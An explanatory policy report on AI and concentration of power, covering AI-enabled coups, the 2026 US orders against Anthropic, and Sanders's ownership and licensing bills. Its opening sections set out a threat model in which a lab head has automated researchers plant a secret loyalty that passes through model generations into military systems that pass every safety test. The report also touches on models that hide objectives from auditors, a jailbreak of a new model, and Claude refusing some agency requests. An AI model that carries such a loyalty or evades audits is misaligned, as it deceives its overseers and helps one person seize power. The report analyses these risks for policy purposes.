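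The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people's cooperation. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but few took place in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be. Civil servants can also refuse an illegal order or tell the press about it. A leader who replaced soldiers and civil servants with obedient AI systems would no longer need their cooperation.

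Such a system could enable a coup without being designed for one. Suppose the armed forces, hurrying to keep up with a rival, buy robots trained to obey both the law and the president, and nobody specifies which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order. The whole army would not have to be automated, because a coup needs little force when everyone else stands aside. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. American troops would be much less likely to stand aside.

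The second danger is a hidden loyalty, which means that an AI system appears to serve an institution but secretly serves one person. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI lab would be best placed to create one:

1. The lab replaces its human researchers with AI systems that follow the chief executive's instructions.
2. The chief executive tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him.
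3. Those models pass the loyalty on to the systems they design.
4. The armed forces eventually buy robots or software with the same loyalty, which pass every safety test and wait for an order.

Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but this deception is basic and easy to discover. Adding a sophisticated secret loyalty to a major model today would take a lot of technical work, so colleagues of anyone attempting it would probably notice, but automating the research would remove those colleagues. No one knows whether inspectors will be able to find more sophisticated loyalties.

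The third danger is exclusive access. A lab might have good reasons to withhold a system that can hack or design weapons, first from the public and later from most of its own staff. Its chief executive or a senior official could demand an exemption, citing productivity or national security. If AI then began to improve itself, the gap between the capabilities available to this person and to everyone else could grow quickly. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months of fully automated AI research would bring three years of progress at recent rates. In that case, a four-month lead would roughly equal the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

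Someone with sole access to an advanced AI system could use it to hack military equipment or develop weapons in secret. A president could gain power more slowly by using it to win elections, find loopholes in the constitution and enforce neglected laws against opponents. Many of these steps would be legal, so officials and judges might not recognise the danger until the president could ignore them.

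The same tools would help the new ruler stay in power. Strikes and resignations would achieve little if AI systems could do the work, and the ruler could even replace the allies who had helped with the takeover. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would also depend less on its citizens' prosperity, as happens in some oil-rich countries.

This is a chain of possibilities, with no estimate of how likely the whole chain is. The military routes mostly require robots that can replace soldiers, which don't yet exist. Exclusive access is the more immediate concern because it needs only very capable software and a small group that can keep that software to itself.

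### A government project and a private monopoly

Davidson and colleagues consider the risk serious even with several similar companies, but significantly higher with one leading developer. Much of that increase would occur no matter who owned the developer.

| | Several similar companies | Private monopoly | Government project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who could find a hidden loyalty | Experts at rival labs | Nobody with equal expertise | Nobody with equal expertise |
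| Sources of AI for the armed forces | Several | One | One |
| Commercial reason to share the best systems | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| People best placed to seize power | Executives or officials | The chief executive | The president or the project's head |
| Independence from the president | Considerable | Some | Little |

A government project would mainly increase the danger from officials. The president already commands the armed forces, so demanding that military AI obey presidential orders would sound reasonable. Officials could also use secrecy rules to restrict access to the project's best systems. A separate company can refuse to change its contract or its model, but a project that answers to the president would remove that obstacle.

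A private monopoly would mainly increase the danger from executives. A chief executive has wide authority over the company and could build up factories and robots under cover of ordinary business. American law allows monopolies that don't behave anti-competitively, and antitrust cases often take years. But the government would at least be a separate institution with its own reasons to resist.

Aschenbrenner preferred a government project to a start-up partly because generals can refuse illegal orders. That is a good argument as long as armies consist of people. If the project succeeded and the armed forces replaced soldiers with its AI systems, this restraint would disappear unless the designers had built an equivalent into the systems.

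Forethought disputes the argument that the government may as well run AGI development because rising costs will produce a monopoly anyway. It argues that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two developers could split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government could also make the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best. These measures would limit the leader's advantage without putting it under the president's control.

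### Safeguards for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse would have a civilian board of technical experts oversee the project. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or block the training of larger models and their use inside the project. Before each major stage, researchers would have to present evidence that it was safe to continue, and they could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved.

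Her main model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. That board can demand access and a reply to its advice, but the Energy Department can reject the advice. An AGI board, however, would make the final decisions on technical safety.

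She also wants an inspector general with expertise in AI. American inspectors general can demand records, and the defence secretary must report to Congress twice a year on the findings of the Pentagon's inspector general. A separate team would estimate the project's risks, so that the people making decisions couldn't adjust the estimates to suit themselves. Any technical employee could briefly halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

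These safeguards deal mainly with accidents and loss of control. Hastings-Woodhouse says the concentration of power is beyond the scope of her study, and she deliberately gives her proposed board no say in how the government uses the system. A model that worked perfectly and obeyed only the president might pass every safety check. She does want a plan for an attempted power grab inside the project, possibly including military intervention, but that would help only if the armed forces didn't depend on the project's systems.

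Davidson and colleagues want congressional committees, courts and, ideally, allied governments to oversee any central project, and they suggest that Congress approve the appointment and removal of its leaders. Published rules would require the AI to obey the law, serve no party and refuse to help create hidden loyalties. Employees, outside auditors and representatives of every major party would have access to the AI's advice on strategy, so that no faction could use it alone. Several companies could sell versions of the project's models.

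Another of their rules is that the armed forces should use AI from several independent projects. A government that had merged every frontier lab couldn't follow it.

Foreign partners could provide a stronger check. Under the plan in Forethought's note on an international project, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what rules it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding countries. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and its leaders could shut down the project's data centres. The author admits that the United States might not accept the shutdown switches, and has become more hesitant about the idea since writing the note.

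### Which safeguards secrecy would weaken

Secrecy would harm outside auditing most. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers who could examine a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors of a national project would need even deeper access, but officials might see each auditor as a possible source of leaks. Qualified auditors would also be scarce, since the project might already have recruited most of the experts.

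Publishing the AI's rules would be less useful if officials could keep some of them secret. The public might read that the AI must obey the law without learning about a classified exception. The Pentagon inspector general's reports become public within 60 days, but without material that could threaten national security. In a project whose main secret is what its AI can do, that material could make up most of the report. Congress could still read the full version if enough members had permission.

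Courts would struggle too, because the government can ask judges to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. Sharing access with other companies would be hard under RAND's level 5 security.

Employees might be the first to notice a problem, but they would have weak protection. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal process in which an employee could object anonymously through a representative and a panel would settle the dispute. No one has tested whether existing law would protect such an employee from retaliation. To be protected, contractors must report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risks of AI. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

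Secrecy would do less damage to the board, the power to pause and rules requiring several people to approve a decision, because these can all work inside a guarded site. But they depend on insiders willing to object, and AI systems might eventually replace most of those insiders. Davidson and colleagues therefore want employees to keep some influence over development even after AI can do their jobs, though the leaders of a rushed project would be tempted to refuse this.

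## The US government's orders against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude without limits, which it could do as a company separate from the government. The US government responded with two orders that had no public precedent. In March the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models. The orders show how officials used coercive powers on a frontier developer and what happened next, although neither was meant to create a national project.

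### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of the relationship is Judge Rita Lin's list of undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than the public. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

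In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its own AI platform and told Anthropic to replace the remaining limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include a similar clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

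Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Calling a company too dangerous to use is hard to reconcile with forcing it to supply a product the government considers essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

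The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also told every company that did business with the military to end "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. The formal determinations followed on 3 March. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts still haven't decided whether a president can use it to remove limits set by a developer.

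### Who should set limits on military use

The government's main argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the armed forces fight. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, described operational control as belonging to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The Justice Department also warned that uncertainty about which tasks Claude would perform could disable military systems during an operation.

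Michael told the court, for example, that in a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call. In November 2026 Michael made a simpler version of the argument on CNBC, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces. He said that if Anthropic wouldn't let its software help develop weapons, weapons makers, who are the Pentagon's supply chain, couldn't use it.

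Anthropic argued that it knew its product's weaknesses better than its customers did. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law wasn't written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The government replied that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian account citing Al Jazeera, the military reportedly used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Lin's order doesn't identify the operation the executive asked about, but it records that Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

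The technical argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A manufacturer can reasonably warn that its product will fail at a task, but whether the state should analyse its citizens' data on a huge scale is a political question. Anthropic also admitted that dropping either limit would contradict its values. The Pentagon was therefore right that a private company wanted to rule out some uses of its product on principle.

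That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Lin accepted that it could choose any supplier. But it is a much weaker reason to stop other agencies and private companies from dealing with Anthropic.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Section 3252 of the US military code lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) could lead to a wider ban across the civilian government after a review by several agencies, according to Newsmax. The company filed both cases on 9 March.

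Anthropic won the first ruling, in California, where Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. She wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the case touched on "an important public debate". On 8 April, while the United States was at war with Iran, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

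The final rulings came a month apart.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one first | Yes, it got prompt notice and could contest the decision |
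| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The designation stands |

The judges disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. Lin found that a company openly insisting on contract terms isn't the kind of saboteur that section 3252 describes. FASCSA also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad intent, and that Anthropic does so when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

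The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin relied heavily on what officials had written at the time. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo in which Michael said the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin thought nobody would treat a suspected saboteur this way.

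The DC Circuit majority accepted the government's explanation that it had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the government considered essential. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage".

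The evidence on that point is mixed. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic showed that it couldn't reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government dropped the claim. The remaining concern was that Anthropic might build a restriction into a future model before delivering it. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, although testers can miss a restriction that rarely takes effect.

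Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Washington ruling could therefore apply to any AI company that sells to the Pentagon. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson raised this concern in her dissent, writing that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had intended the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

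On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. The California victory had removed the wider bans but not the FASCSA designation, so contractors still couldn't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

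### Lost business and the response of other companies

Federal agencies acted on the president's post within hours. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI service for government, suspended all Anthropic models that day, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. Within about a week, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several offices of the Commerce Department had done the same. The agency that maintains American nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work that used Anthropic's AI. The order took only a few days to carry out inside the government, though it would have been hard to impose on a large company's private customers.

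The effect soon spread to private customers. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen". Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

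That estimate comes from a company seeking help from a court, and it assumed that the full bans would remain in force, but Lin suspended them after a month. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul. The shares closed that day at $97.17 and had fallen to about $88 by the next morning. The designation didn't ruin the company, but nobody outside it can say how much more it would have earned without the designation.

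The Pentagon also had to replace a product its staff liked. Its chief information officer gave departments 180 days from early March to remove Claude. In June, the Pentagon said it had already moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models (Fortune, 2026). The deadline fell around 1 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled, so even if Anthropic had won there, most of the military's AI work would already have gone to its rivals.

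OpenAI, one of those rivals, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed its protections as "safety theater". Employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless supported Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity. Thirty-eight people working in the industry warned that punishing the company would discourage the experts who best understand AI from discussing its dangers. Groups that seldom agree, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute, also filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

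Competition both strengthened and weakened Anthropic's position. The company could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had many other customers, but the Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other labs were willing to accept those terms. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

### Talk of nationalisation

The dispute made nationalisation a common topic in the industry. Altman, answering questions online after announcing OpenAI's agreement, said he had long thought it might be better for a government project to build AGI, but that this didn't seem likely on the current path. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told a technology conference in March that AI companies would bring nationalisation on themselves if they took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the military.

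Both men run companies that sell to the Pentagon, and neither was describing a government plan. Karp's remark is best understood as a warning to other executives to cooperate. Hegseth's threats also stopped short of nationalisation, since Anthropic's shareholders would still have owned the company.

### The export-control order of June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards against dangerous uses, such as finding weaknesses in other people's software. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed, and only selected security specialists, infrastructure companies and biology researchers could use it.

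At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The order also covered the company's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued it under export-control law. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model.

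Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 available. It said it had to cut off all users to be sure of complying. Many customers reach a model through other software, so Anthropic would have had to find out the nationality of people it never dealt with directly. An American firm with a single foreign contractor could have broken the rules without knowing it.

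The government didn't publish its reasons. Anthropic said officials had told it about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reports that officials had found ways around the safeguards. Anthropic watched a demonstration and concluded that it revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known. It said other public models could find similar flaws without a jailbreak.

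According to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, Anthropic said that its own testers, American agencies, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a method that defeated them all. The company admitted that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, but argued that if one narrow weakness were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one.

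Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check its account without seeing the government's evidence. Officials had some reason for concern, since Anthropic itself had withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public in April because of its hacking abilities. But an export control is an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same trick as a foreign one, and the order as written would have left him with access. It made more sense as a way to keep the models from foreign governments, though any of them could have hired an American to use the models for them.

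Some observers saw the order as further punishment for the dispute with the Pentagon, Fortune reported. Hegseth encouraged this view two days later by boasting that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever". However, the order came from a different department, and Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. The company sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue its case.

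The Commerce Department lifted the controls about 18 days after imposing them. The department never explained them, even to Anthropic, according to Zafar (2026) in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. The company had restored access to both models by 1 July. No court had ruled on whether the order was lawful.

The measured costs are small compared with the number of people affected, since few users had built much on models that were three days old. The forecasting company FutureSearch used a financial model to estimate the damage to Anthropic's value. Its central estimate of about $1.1 trillion hardly changed, but its pessimistic estimate fell to about $627 billion and recovered only to about $720 billion once the ban ended. The model also put the company's most likely listing date in November after the ban, which turned out to be right. These estimates are not observed losses,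 but they suggest that investors would worry more about another ban than about the 18-day ban itself.

### Lessons for a national project

Officials found it much easier to exclude Anthropic than to get what they wanted from it. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to remove two limits on Claude. It ended up with much less access to Claude, or none, which was acceptable because other companies supplied similar products. A national project, however, would need the country's best researchers and models, so officials would have to buy a lab's cooperation or compel it. In Anthropic's case, they did not use the one power that might have compelled the company.

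Compulsion might not have worked for long anyway. Anthropic's staff could have resigned, and an order under the Defense Production Act would not have made them retrain Claude well for work they objected to. The dispute provides no evidence of how many would have left, but it does show that a well-financed company can resist the government for months without collapsing. Aschenbrenner, who expects a "voluntary" merger, doesn't really allow for this.

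The June order gives some idea of how strict vetting would affect a lab. Under a citizens-only rule, foreign researchers would lose access to the models they had helped to build, as Anthropic's did for 18 days. If the Harris brothers' source was right about how many frontier lab researchers are foreign-born, the order may have shut out a large share of Anthropic's researchers. A guarded site could check passports, so it wouldn't have to cut off Americans too, but it would exclude foreign researchers for years.

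The order also made no public exception for allies. British officials had helped to test Fable 5, but British users lost access along with everyone else. Any ally that Aschenbrenner hoped to bring into an American project would have to consider that Washington had cut off its access to a commercial model on a Friday evening without explanation. It might reasonably ask for encrypted weights or votes of its own, like those in Forethought's plan for an international project.

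Both episodes also bear on the danger of concentrated power. Lin found that officials had punished a company for criticising them, and the appeals court found that they hadn't. Whichever court was right, the president used social media to announce a ban before anyone had written the legal justification, and agencies obeyed at once. Anthropic could still publish its side, sue, and sell to other customers. A secret project would have no customers, and its staff could lose their clearances for speaking to the press.

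However, the government acted against a single company it had come to regard as hostile, and it never tried to pool the labs' chips or take over their research. A government project that paid companies well and kept their leaders on good terms with the White House might avoid most of these conflicts. Neither order gave China a reason to fear a sudden American lead, so they aren't evidence of how Beijing would respond to a project that did.

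## Bills for public ownership and licensing, and the voluntary accord

Officials acted against Anthropic under laws that Congress had written for other purposes. In the same year, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced two bills designed for AI. One would give the public a half share in the largest AI companies, and the other would ban superintelligence and require a licence to build advanced models. President Trump resisted binding rules and relied mostly on the companies' promises.

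### A tax paid in shares

Sanders introduced the first bill on 18 June 2026. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a one-time tax of 50%, which companies would pay in their own stock. It would apply to any company that takes in at least $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies would owe the tax 90 days after the law passed, and a start-up that passed the threshold later would owe it 90 days after doing so. A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would have to separate them from its AI operations, so that the public owned a share of only the AI business.

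To give the public half, a company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. A company normally needs the approval of its board or shareholders to issue that much stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out that the bill would override those rules.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that the public's shares would be worth $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. That is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for every American. Many AI companies pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, the public stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

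Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from a list Congress supplies, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Sanders says the public must be able to "slow it down". With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a shareholder majority, such as a merger of two labs. But shareholders rarely vote on what a company trains or when it releases a model, so the commission would have to influence those decisions through the directors it helped to elect.

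The annual payments might also make the commissioners reluctant to slow AI development. If a pause halved the companies' market value, it would halve every American's payment too. The commissioners would have to promote both public safety and the fund's financial solvency, and the summary doesn't specify which takes priority.

### Objections to the share tax

In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, the law professor Ilya Somin (2026) argues that the plan violates the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. He says that stock is private property and that seizing half of a business is confiscation, just as seizing half of a house would be. If the courts agreed and ordered compensation, the government would owe about $7 trillion by the sponsor's estimate, more than a fifth of annual GDP.

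Somin was writing about a newspaper article by Sanders. The bill, published two weeks later, calls the measure an excise tax, which helps its defenders because the Supreme Court has said that ordinary taxes are not takings. But a tax that takes half of certain companies, in voting shares instead of money, looks a lot like confiscation, and it is unclear how the courts would treat it.

Sanders defends the plan on moral grounds, saying the companies built their models from the books, songs and computer code of millions of people, without permission or payment, so the wealth should return to the public. This is a better argument for paying the writers and artists, many of whom are foreign. The fund would exclude everyone abroad while paying Americans who had contributed nothing.

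Somin also warns that the plan would give the government dangerous control over a vital industry. In the dispute over Claude, for example, a president who wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use would have had more influence if commissioners he had nominated held half of the company's votes.

Other critics told The Center Square that the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. To prevent this, the bill would tax a company that moves offshore if Americans still manage it from the United States or if most of its shareholders stay the same. But those rules couldn't stop a founder from starting a new company in London or Singapore.

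The leading labs have supported public funds, a much milder version of the idea because a fund can share profits without holding half the votes. OpenAI has proposed a fund that gives every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI.

Spencer Ackerman, by contrast, would consider Sanders's bill too weak because it would leave the same executives in charge. In October 2026 he called for full nationalisation, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. But if advanced AI is such a weapon, he also has to explain why a president should hold it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which a nationalised lab could not have done.

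### A ban, a pause and a licence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives the bill's two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. The second covers any AI that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

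The first definition sets a fairly low bar. It would ban a system that was slightly better than people at most mental tasks, which many researchers would call AGI rather than superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set an even lower bar, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Even with the later wording, a regulator would have to decide which tasks to count and whether to compare a model with an average person or an expert.

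The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" abilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. Casar's statement, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, adds developing new AI in place of humans, which is close to the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja proposed for deterrence. The item on deception is harder to apply, because an ordinary chatbot can already write a convincing lie on request.

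The bill would immediately stop work on "advanced" systems, which it defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best model of 2023, at roughly 2 × 10^25, so a three-year-old model would count as advanced. The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, which only required companies to notify the government. A few thousand H100 chips could do 10^25 operations in 100 days, so the pause would affect many companies besides the frontier labs.

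A fixed limit on computation also restricts capabilities less as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, as Aschenbrenner described, a run just below the limit in 2026 could achieve what would have taken 27 times the limit in 2023, which is more than ten times the computation GPT-4 used. So the same limit could halt work on fairly ordinary large models at first and, a few years later, allow models more capable than any that existed when Congress set it.

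The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules, which could take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of its founding law in 2002, but it took over existing agencies and their employees. An AI department would have to compete with the labs for experts, and a president who opposed it could prolong the pause by not appointing anyone.

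After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Company decision-makers and outsiders who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their assets and their permission to operate. The sponsors say these prison terms are similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

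Some people inside the industry support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

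### Would a pause at home help China?

Casar said some people in the technology industry reject a compulsory American pause unless other countries also agree to pause. The bill would require the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls against developers abroad, but American companies would have to stop before any agreement existed. A long pause could use up the whole American lead if China is close behind, while a short pause during a large lead would do less harm and might give both governments time to negotiate.

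A law might reassure Beijing more than a president's promise would, because only Congress could repeal it. But Chinese officials would want to know whether the law also bound the American government. The sponsors' summary describes a ban on any "person or entity" developing superintelligence and doesn't mention military or intelligence projects. If Congress exempted those, a secret national project would be the only legal way to build superintelligence.

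Licensing also raises problems at home. David Sacks's complaint that compliance costs favour big labs applies to it. A 10^25 threshold would exempt most small models trained from scratch, but it might not exempt a small company that adapts a large model trained by someone else.

A licensing office would also have power over information. Millions of people ask AI models about politics, and an official who disliked a model's answers could delay its approval and cite safety. This is a realistic concern, because the government never published its reasons for restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Congress could reduce the danger by publishing the tests in advance and letting companies appeal to a court.

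### Promises made to the White House

The administration's approach has mostly been voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June Trump signed an executive order creating a process for developers to share models with the government before public release. Such a review can find faults early, but it doesn't protect a company from later government action. Anthropic says American agencies helped test Fable 5 before the government restricted it.

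Under the White House accord of September, the leading labs promised to monitor their models' abilities, set up internal teams to do so and work with outside auditors. An independent committee would oversee the teams and judge whether the companies were keeping the accord. Trump called the accord morally binding. The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reports that the companies met government officials in early December to discuss the next steps. They promised to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year. The White House said the companies wanted the committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

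The main objection is that a company can miss these deadlines without breaking any law. Casar says letting firms make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and says none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. The labs have asked for more government oversight, so the administration can't say it is only sparing them unwanted rules.

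Supporters of the accord can reply that it took effect in months, while neither of Sanders's bills has left committee. Auditors may also find problems that a company would rather fix than defend in public. Audits will have this effect only if auditors can publish their findings, or at least report them to the government, and if companies can't quietly replace strict auditors.

Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is supposed to coordinate federal agencies so that the United States keeps its lead in AI, and it must deliver a report within 120 days. That goal makes it closer to a national project than to Sanders's bills, but it doesn't direct the labs' research.

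On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's. National Law Review describes six duties, including organising criminal and civil cases, setting enforcement priorities and advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force focuses mainly on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and much less on what developers train. It has asked prosecutors to tell it when they want to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges. They don't seem to need its approval, but companies under investigation would have another set of officials in Washington to lobby.

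### After the November elections

Sanders's bills already had little chance in a Republican Congress. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, so he must start again in January, when the members elected on 3 November take office. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he plans to revive the ban then. The votes against data centres in the November elections may persuade some members that restricting AI is popular, although voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills and local pollution. Trump remains president, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

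### Costs shared with a national project

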